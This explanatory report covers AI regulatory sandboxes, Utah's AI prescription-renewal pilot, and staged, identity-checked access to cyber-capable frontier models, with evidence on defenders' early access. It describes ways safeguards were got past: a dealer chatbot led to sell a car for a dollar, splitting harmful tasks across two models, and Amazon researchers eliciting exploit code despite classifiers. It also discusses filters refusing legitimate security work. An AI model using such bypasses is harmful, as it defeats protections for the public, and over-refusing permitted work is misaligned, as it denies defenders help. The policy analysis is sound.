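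The State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, although the reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. The reviewers also judged each case on the information the system had collected, so they might never learn of a symptom it had failed to ask about. The state has since commissioned an independent evaluation.

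Doctors outside the company objected early. In a letter on 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice that a drug has stopped working, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was running. Officials refused the next day because a doctor was still checking every renewal. Their reason addressed the immediate danger, but not what would happen when the checks stopped.

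In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require patients' medical records. The database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not their blood pressure, kidney function or recent diagnoses. The office admitted that such records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It decided against requiring them because, by one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no regular doctor, and a strict rule would exclude many of the people with the most to gain. The office recommended that Doctronic ask patients for their records or offer a free video appointment, and record why anyone refused both.

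The office also argued that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory tests. Yet in the same memorandum it proposed requiring recent test results for three drugs that prevent blood clots and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. It also wanted to remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. The list evidently had fewer safeguards than the office believed, even after several doctors and pharmacists had reviewed it.

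Doctronic had told reporters that its malpractice insurance held the AI system to the same standard as a doctor, but its terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and limited most claims to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was more. The office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals.

A pilot can also expand gradually without anyone examining each change closely. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy professor, on this "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. Doctronic already hopes to add injected drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe.

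Utah has little evidence of benefits yet. After about three months, officials at the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that they would measure most benefits in later phases. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. The contract runs for only 12 months from late October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year. A slow first phase protects patients, but it leaves less time for the pilot's main purpose, which is to learn how the system performs when no doctor checks its decisions beforehand.

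### Regulatory sandboxes

Utah's arrangement is a regulatory sandbox, in which a government relaxes certain rules for a particular company while that company tests a product under supervision. The law sets the place, the task and the time limit. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known sandbox in 2016, for new financial products.

Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires every member state to have at least one sandbox. The deadline was 2 August 2026, but lawmakers have agreed to extend it to August 2027. A company and the authority running the sandbox agree on a plan for developing and testing an AI system for a limited time before it goes on sale. The authority can stop the tests if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not face fines under the Act, but it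 must still compensate anyone it harms. At the end, the company receives a report on the test results, which it can use as evidence that its product complies with the law.

Article 60 allows companies to test certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or education, on real people outside a sandbox. The company must submit a plan to the regulator, and in countries whose law permits it, the plan counts as approved if the regulator doesn't reply within 30 days. The tests may last six months and be extended once for another six. Participants must generally give informed consent and may leave at any time, and the company must be able to reverse or ignore the system's decisions. These rules meet several of van de Poel's conditions for a responsible experiment. But a six-month test will miss harms that take longer to appear, and reversing a decision may not help a job applicant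 if someone else already has the job.

The evidence that sandboxes help companies is stronger than the evidence that they teach regulators much about safety. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms entering the British financial sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years. Investors may have valued the regulator's attention or the clearer rules, but neither would mean that the products were safer.

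Most of what Utah officials have visibly learned is how to run a pilot. In October 2026 the state approved three more, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. One, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments to patients without an existing prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla met with the medical board before approval, and that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

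| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing prescriptions | Writing new prescriptions for acne |
| Drugs | About 190 | 8 creams, gels and similar treatments |
| Doctor checks every case beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor checks every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

Nolla's system has more freedom than Doctronic's, but its drugs can do much less damage, so checking fewer patients is reasonable. The other two pilots cover renewals and exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. Both companies need the regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight, so it is less likely to be reduced by default. The state says it has about 40 more proposals to evaluate. If it approves many of them, supervising the pilots properly may be harder than designing them.

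### Why general-purpose models resist limits by task

A driverless taxi's domain is a set of physical conditions, which sensors can measure fairly accurately. The taxi can check its position on a map several times a second, and a passenger cannot get it to drive to another city. A general-purpose language model has no comparable boundary, because its task is whatever the user types.

A company can instruct a model to discuss only certain subjects, but these instructions are easy to get around. In 2023 a Chevrolet dealer in California put a chatbot based on ChatGPT on its website to answer questions about cars. Visitors got it to write computer code, and one got it to agree to sell him a new car for a dollar. The dealer did not honour the offer. A better filter would have stopped both requests, since neither had much to do with choosing a car.

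Filters work less well when the permitted and forbidden tasks use the same words. A website's owner and an attacker may both ask a model to find weak points in the site's security, and the correct answer is the same for both. They differ in what they intend to do next, which may not appear in the request. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker would also deny the owner help with repairing the site.

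A user can also get around a limit on tasks by dividing a forbidden task into parts, which isn't possible with a limit on where a self-driving car can drive. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt used a capable model that refuses harmful requests for the difficult but innocent parts of a task, and a weaker model that refuses less for the easy but harmful parts. Together, the two could complete tasks that the first would refuse and the second couldn't do alone.

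Doctronic's system shows a more reliable way to confine a model, which is to limit what the system can do. Its conversations are open-ended, and outside testers found that determined users could exploit its weaknesses. But separate controls, much like the pharmacists' checks on clozapine, stop it from dispensing controlled substances, whatever a patient gets it to say.

This works because Doctronic's system has one important power, sending a renewal to a pharmacy, and an ordinary program can check each renewal against a list. A general-purpose chatbot mainly produces information, which the user can apply to anything. If the model can also act, its developer can restrict its tools, but a web browser or the ability to run code is useful for nearly every task, good or bad. When a developer cannot tell what a request is for, it may still be able to check who is making it.

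## Limiting who may use a frontier AI model

In 2019, GPT-2 became the first language model that OpenAI held back for fear of misuse. The model continued any text a user gave it, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released weaker versions first and did not try to check who was using the model.

### GPT-2

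OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. It published the smallest, with 124 million weights, in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that larger versions tended to write more coherently, so OpenAI wanted to study each one before releasing the next. OpenAI also hoped that other researchers would use the time to work on countermeasures, and that the public would become more skeptical of what it read.

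OpenAI gave four academic partners early use of GPT-2. Cornell studied how easily its text fooled people, and the others studied its biases, ways to detect its writing, and how terrorists might use it. OpenAI's own staff watched online forums where people had organised disinformation or harassment before. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and it had declined by mid-May. Nobody seemed to have built anything. Solaiman and colleagues admit that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe, so the monitoring gave decent evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about the people best able to do harm.

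Others copied GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, made his own version but decided not to publish it. Two researchers from Brown University published theirs in August, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI concluded that withholding the largest version no longer offered much protection, since it had already described how the model worked.

From the start, critics thought the caution was misplaced. Hugh Zhang, an AI researcher, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that people had learned to doubt photographs because they knew about Photoshop, and that wide release would teach them to doubt text in the same way. Others suspected a publicity stunt, or complained that academics could not check OpenAI's claims without access to the model. The predicted flood of fake news did not follow, which supports the critics,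 but OpenAI could not have known that in February, and nine months is a short delay. The real weakness of the staged release was that OpenAI could not take back a model it had already released, although it could decide not to release the next size.

### Hosted access

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it hosted the model instead of publishing the weights. To get access, developers had to join a waiting list, which OpenAI dropped in November 2021. They also needed OpenAI's approval before offering products that used the model to the public.

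Toby Shevlane, a researcher then at Oxford, called this approach "structured access" in a 2022 paper of that name. The developer lets people use an AI system in controlled ways without giving them the system itself, much as a library lets a reader consult a rare manuscript at a desk but not take it home. Some controls govern what people can do with the model, and others prevent them from getting around those controls by copying or altering it.

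A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also filter it differently for different users. It can give a stranger a heavily filtered version and a hospital's security team a less filtered one, and later change what either one gets.

### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic now offers the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. When it released them on 9 June 2026, they differed only in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of organisations that defend important software.

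The main safeguard on Fable is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks both plainly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software attacks, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find weak points in a program. It also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably innocent, so someone who tricks the classifiers slightly will usually get answers only to requests in that margin. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than ever before, knowing that this would annoy honest users.

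Filters of this kind block many legitimate requests from security professionals. Suppose a model receives 100,000 security requests a day, 100 of them from attackers, and a filter stops 95% of the attackers' requests and 10% of everyone else's. The filter lets through 5 malicious requests and blocks 9,990 innocent ones. Suppose the developer then checks identities and switches the filter off for people who pass. If the people who pass account for 80% of the innocent requests and 5% of the malicious ones, the filter will block about 2,000 innocent requests instead of 9,990, and about 10 malicious requests will get through instead of 5. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why developers are interested in checking people as well as requests. The drawback is that the few attackers who pass the check face no filter, although the developer has their names.

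Anthropic set up its current checks on 6 October 2026. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides approved users into three tiers, all with access to Mythos.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on a system to test it; writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on power grids, flight systems and the like |
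| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| Reviewer | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a selfie. A company asking for Red Team Access must provide evidence of its work, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. Approved users generally must let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares these rules with the checks that American banks must make on their customers.

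Much of the programme is meant to stop approved users from passing on their access. The higher tiers require phishing-resistant sign-in and devices that the organisation controls. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its users lose access until it is back within the limit.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the tiers after many defenders complained that AI models from all the leading companies refused their requests. A refusal can come from a filter around the model or from the model's training, and OpenAI adjusts these separately. At the launch on 10 August, Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

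OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as ways to bypass a login. Ordinary Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol with Blue access 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. Removing the filters through Blue access made almost no difference to the most sensitive work, because the model still declined it. The test didn't measure the less alarming tasks Blue was meant for, such as reviewing code.

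OpenAI has since reduced what Blue provides. According to OpenAI, its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users and relaxes them only under Red, which individuals cannot apply for. Even approved users have to turn on the looser setting, so they don't use it by accident for routine work such as a spreadsheet.

A developer can also let people benefit from a model without giving them direct access to it. Since August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because it lets an attacker steer the model. This seems right, and withholding that access makes a general-purpose model almost as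 easy to confine as Doctronic's prescription system. However, a list of flaws is useful to an attacker who has stolen the code.

### The restricted releases of 2026

| Release | Who chose the first users | Purpose of the restriction | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Anthropic | Repair important software before attackers have similar models | Mythos 5 replaced it in June |
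| Mythos 5, 9 June | Anthropic, later with government approval | The same | Anthropic opened its verification tiers in October |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | OpenAI and the US government | Government testing; finding out whether safeguards blocked honest work | The government approved general release on 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | OpenAI | Keep its full cyber abilities to a few testers | General release followed, with those abilities blocked |
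| GPT-6 Cyber, 5 November | OpenAI | Authorised security research | OpenAI planned to admit all Red customers within weeks |
| Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Anthropic, through verification | Keep the less filtered version from attackers | No planned end |

The first of these, Project Glasswing, was a limited release meant to help defenders prepare. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, which volunteers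 often maintain.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source organisations. After the free period, the model would cost $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to it and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. It said a model this strong would need better safeguards before general release, and it intended to test those safeguards on a less dangerous model.

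On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most of the partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. By then the partners were finding flaws faster than anyone could repair them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. Seven days after the expansion, it released Fable 5 to the public. The safeguards may have been ready by then, since Anthropic had doubled the staff working on them, but outsiders probably could not have learned much in a week about whether they were.

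President Trump signed an executive order on government review of AI models the same day as the expansion. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies would develop a classified test of a model's cyber abilities, and a developer whose model exceeded the threshold could let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The order explicitly created no power to require a licence. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme. Two powerful models arrived before then.

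### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The episode shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model, and that a limit on who may use a model is only as precise as the developer's knowledge of its users. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration among security companies that relied on the models.

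Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same, and that every model it tried could write that code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. If so, suspending Fable kept very little from attackers. Anthropic did this testing itself, but the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also examined the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extremely strong.

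Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. It thought that a general rule of withdrawing models over one narrow weakness would stop all new releases, because nobody knows how to make a model that users can never trick.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming. The government let a group of American organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a weakness had to be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a scale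 that would score a technique by how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the models of the autumn

Before OpenAI released its next model, two White House offices asked the company to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first such request to an American AI company, and quotes a source who attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations on 26 June.

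Accounts differ on who chose the customers. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report OpenAI's account that it shared names and the government gave feedback. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials approved each customer. The two accounts may describe much the same process, since OpenAI is unlikely to have ignored an objection. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the customers' names or what kinds of organisation they were.

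OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the preview would test whether the safeguards prevented misuse and whether honest users could still do their normal work. Twenty organisations making thousands of requests can provide good evidence about normal work but little about misuse, because vetting had excluded anyone likely to misuse the model. To test the safeguards against misuse, OpenAI relied on hired testers and on an automated search for weaknesses that used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

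CAISI evaluated the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent staff to Washington to answer questions. The preview ended after 13 days, when the administration approved a general release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director had been involved, according to Quartz (2026). He said officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. Neither side published the criteria the model had to meet, so it is hard to tell whether the release date was based on evidence or politics.

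OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was the first that might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI warned of this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and confirmed it on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The public version refused advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers got access to the full abilities. OpenAI later shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved in internal tests.

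OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a few Daybreak Red customers on 5 November. Customers in the Red tier need separate approval to use the model, although OpenAI planned to extend it to all of them in the following weeks. OpenAI said the model had helped find 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser, according to CNA.

TecAdmin (2026) lists the releases that followed. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, to verified users. Google put its strongest Gemini model on general sale on 10 November after a short preview for defenders. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to its customers, although it rates both at the Critical level. OpenAI tightened the models' safeguards and acknowledges that these block some legitimate security work.

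In April a developer with a dangerous model held it back. By November the usual practice was to sell such a model to everyone with strong filters and to a smaller group with weaker ones. The smaller group has grown. In April only about 50 organisations, chosen by Anthropic, could use its most capable model for security work. Since October an independent researcher with a passport and a paid account has been able to apply for the current one, with the safeguards of the lowest tier. The price has also fallen by about two-thirds.

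### Who should choose the users

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Several of Glasswing's launch partners sell security products, and a rival that had to wait for access could reasonably complain. Small organisations are also at a disadvantage. A rural water company's customers depend on it, but an attack on it would not affect 100 million people.

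Both developers have partly addressed this objection. Anthropic now publishes its criteria, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. OpenAI says it is spending $1 billion on subsidised Daybreak access for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others. But Anthropic may withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a company deciding whether to rely on Mythos has to consider that risk.

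Having the government choose who gets access may not be better. Officials know more about foreign hackers than a company does, and they don't profit from admitting a customer. But Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who describes an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules. Critics told them that with no published criteria and no appeal, officials could favour some companies over others. OpenAI accepted the June preview but said it should not become normal. Foreigners have another reason to worry, because a government that restricts a model for its own security may put their hospitals last. When Mythos 5 returned in June, only American organisations got it at first.

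An independent body could choose the early users instead. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to do this, partly to make sure the users were varied enough to reveal different faults. The board would also protect outside researchers, who may keep quiet about embarrassing results if the company they are criticising can end their access. This is the best of the proposals, though someone would still have to appoint the board and pay for it. It would also have to work quickly, since the whole GPT-5.6 preview lasted less than a month.

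Independent researchers have lost the most from restricted access. During a closed preview, they cannot check a developer's claims. Afterwards, the public filters apply to them unless they can prove their identity and that their work is legitimate. Anthropic admits them to its lowest tier and gives outsiders' findings some attention through a programme for reporting ways to bypass Fable's safeguards. However, neither company accepts applications from individuals for its advanced attack research tier, although people working alone have found some important flaws.

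### Whether staging adds anything

A limited preview before public release may be unnecessary if a developer tests the model's abilities thoroughly, assumes the tests missed something, makes the safeguards hard to trick, and watches for misuse. The public release would then be safe without a preview, which would only delay it. The case against a preview is even stronger for a model barely more capable than others already on sale, since attackers gain little from the difference.

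No developer does all of this reliably. Anthropic, the American and British governments and private companies had tested Fable 5 for thousands of hours, yet Amazon's researchers still found a way around its safeguards within days. The weakness was apparently minor, but finding it in a limited release would have been less risky than finding it in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The objection also overlooks the need for preparation. Perfect safeguards on Mythos Preview would not have fixed flaws in browsers or protected anyone from a similar model released by a less careful company. Glasswing's partners needed time with Mythos Preview before a model like that existed. The objection is stronger against GPT-5.6's preview, which lasted under two weeks and was mainly meant to check safeguards. OpenAI might have learned as much from a good automated test with a few hundred paid professionals.

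### Why publishing the weights ends staging

All these restrictions depend on the developer keeping the weights private. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 on a Friday evening because every copy was on computers it controlled or rented. If it had published the weights on the Tuesday, the government's order would have come too late to stop others from running the model.

Anyone with Fable's weights could have left out its classifiers, which run separately from the model, and could have trained away much of the model's own tendency to refuse. A published model may also become more dangerous after its release, as people find better ways to use it or connect it to new tools. A developer deciding whether to publish a model therefore has to judge abilities it has not yet shown.

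Weights can also become public by accident. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. After that, Stability AI could no longer delay their release in response to what it learned from the hosted service.

Publishing a model resolves most of the complaints about selecting users, since nobody needs permission and researchers can examine the model itself. A developer can still make publication the last stage, after hosting the model for some months or publishing weaker versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The developer should publish the model only if it would be acceptable even without its safeguards.

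When one developer publishes a model's weights, other developers' restrictions also become less effective. Anthropic found that several models could reproduce the Amazon demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. If somebody publishes a model as capable as Mythos, attackers could use it without applying to Anthropic for access, and Anthropic's checks on applicants would not stop them.

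## What early access for defenders achieved and cost

Checks on who can use Mythos give defenders time to use its new ability before attackers have a comparable model. Whether this defensive window is worth having depends on how much defenders repair before it closes and on what everyone else loses by waiting.

### A bank and an attacker

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs every flaw it finds, but the attacker needs only one that the bank missed.

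In a simplified version with invented numbers, the software has 16 serious flaws. While only the bank has the AI model, it repairs half of the remaining flaws each month. After general release, attackers search too, and the bank has a 90% chance of finding each flaw first. It avoids a breach only by finding every remaining flaw first, so with *n* flaws left, the chance of a breach is 1 − 0.9^*n*.

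| Months of exclusive access | Flaws left at general release | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 81% |
| 1 | 8 | 57% |
| 2 | 4 | 34% |
| 3 | 2 | 19% |
| 4 | 1 | 10% |

A bank with 64 flaws would start at 99.9% and still be at 97% after a month, so a short window may do very little for software with so many flaws.

Suppose also that a breach does 100 points of harm and that each month of exclusive access deprives everyone else of 12 points of benefits. The third month reduces expected harm by about 15 points and the fourth by only 9, so the best window is three months. If each month of delay instead means 30 points of lost benefits, immediate release is best. If the model is worth less to its users than the harm that would remain after the best window, its developer should withhold it. In Gans's more general analysis, too, staged access, immediate release or withholding can be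 best, and a more valuable model can justify a shorter window. When AI makes both attackers and defenders better at searching for vulnerabilities, staged access is the right choice in more cases, though the window need not be longer.

A bank may search too little for flaws during its early-access window if its customers bear most of the loss. Making the bank liable for the harm would give it a reason to search harder, but Gans finds that full liability is not always best, because an attacker who expects repairs will hurry to find flaws before they are fixed. In the example, doubling the bank's effort after general release would cut the attacker's chance of reaching a flaw first from 10% to about 5%. If the attacker then doubled their own effort, the chance would return to 10%, cancelling the benefit of the bank's extra spending. The attacker cannot respond this way during the window because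 they do not yet have the model, so a longer window strengthens the case for full liability.

Strong enough defence might deter attackers. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) studies a game in which the defender of an AI system first commits to a level of testing and repair, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for flaws. The paper distinguishes a fixed stock of flaws from a growing one. If updates keep adding flaws or undoing old repairs, defenders can't clear them all in a single early-access period, and will need good tools permanently as well as a head start.

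### What the firms with access found

Project Glasswing gave a group of large companies early access in April 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the software flaws those companies published with those published by firms outside the programme.

Mosk's data cover 177,104 flaws made public between January 2024 and October 2026. Nearly all have a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the main public register of known flaws. The 13 firms with access are the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. He compares them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules had barred from all its models since the previous September.

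His method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes between groups rather than levels. Suppose disclosures rise from 10 to 30 a month in the group with access and from 2 to 3 in the group without it. If the group with access had also grown by half, it would have reached 15, so the estimate is that access doubled its disclosures. This is correct only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the programme.

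Between April and September, the firms with access published about 120% more flaws than the Chinese trend implied, or about 36 extra per firm each month on a base of 29. Published flaws that could do the most damage increased about two and a half times. Those that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those a program can verify by causing a crash.

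The average firm's own staff found about 4 published flaws a month before the firm had access and 32 afterwards. The firms were not simply clearing a backlog, since the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change.

Companies also repaired flaws as quickly as before. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outsiders' discoveries to software companies, records when it reports each flaw and publishes the flaw once the company has repaired it. Its records rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%, but they cover only repaired flaws, so the slowest cases may be missing.

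Independent researchers, whom companies often pay for each flaw they report, did not have Mythos and now had to compete with firms that did. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They were no more likely to stop working, so their effort probably protected some firms outside the programme. For a typical specialist, the fall amounted to only about one fewer flaw in Glasswing software every two years, and part of it may continue an earlier decline. Newcomers more than made up for the fall, and total reports from outsiders to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled.

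### Whether attacks fell

Mosk finds no sign that publishing more flaws helped attackers, though it could have, since publication tells them where to look and many users are slow to install patches. Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points, about two thirds of its earlier level of 1.4%.

But the number of exploited flaws didn't change. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Before the launch, that was about 1.9% of the roughly 340 flaws they published each month. Publishing two thirds more flaws would lower the share to 1.1% without any drop in the number exploited. Mosk reaches the same conclusion and calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established".

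The extra flaws looked about as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard scoring system. Demonstration attacks also became available for about two thirds more of the Glasswing firms' flaws. Attackers therefore had plenty of new material but apparently did not use it. This is good news about disclosure, but it doesn't show that early access prevented any attacks.

The evidence can't yet show whether early access reduced exploitation. The comparison covers flaws published up to May, and its margin of error for exploitation within three months runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of about 40%. The clearest benefit would be fewer zero-days, which are flaws that attackers are already using when the public learns of them. The Glasswing firms have only about four a month. Before the launch, attackers had already developed exploits for most of the ones they used between April and September,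 so any reduction should appear later.

### How much of the increase was due to early access

Anthropic chose the Glasswing firms because so many people depend on their software. These firms are rich and would probably have used AI to improve their security anyway. Repeating the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier shows no effect, which is reassuring, but the effect of Mythos looks smaller in other checks.

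| Comparison | Increase in published flaws |
|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms, April to September | About 120% |
| The 27 best-known Chinese firms only | About 90% |
| All the Chinese firms, allowing separately for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 | About 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, April and May only | About 40% |

The last figure is low mainly because it covers such a short period; the Chinese comparison gives similar results for its first two months. The third figure is harder to interpret because Western firms had been able to use Claude Opus 4.6 since February and Chinese firms had not, so some of the difference may come from ordinary access to American AI. By July, Western firms could also use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The 120% is best read as the effect of having American models in general, with Mythos responsible for perhaps half of it.

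It is also hard to separate the model's ability from the money spent on using it. Epoch AI, a research institute, points out in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Glasswing's free use of the model probably encouraged an unusually large search, and that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview on code they had already checked with several other AI tools, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a large advance in turning flaws into attacks but not clearly in finding them. It also raised fewer false alarms than its predecessors, which saves a lot of human checking.

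Chinese law also complicates the comparison. Companies must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and nobody may publish the details before a repair exists. Published flaws in Chinese products rose from about 157 to 193 a month. If officials had tightened the rules in response to Mythos, the figures would have fallen instead, making Glasswing's effect look too large. As Mosk acknowledges, no public data could reveal flaws that officials kept out of every database. His study is also a single-author working paper, only weeks old, that other researchers have had little time to check.

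### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Epoch AI (2026) counted only serious flaws, at 21 organisations that include several of the Glasswing firms. These organisations published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before Mythos. This supports Mosk's finding of a large increase, but some of the 21 were outside the original programme, and OpenAI was running its own programme for defenders at the time.

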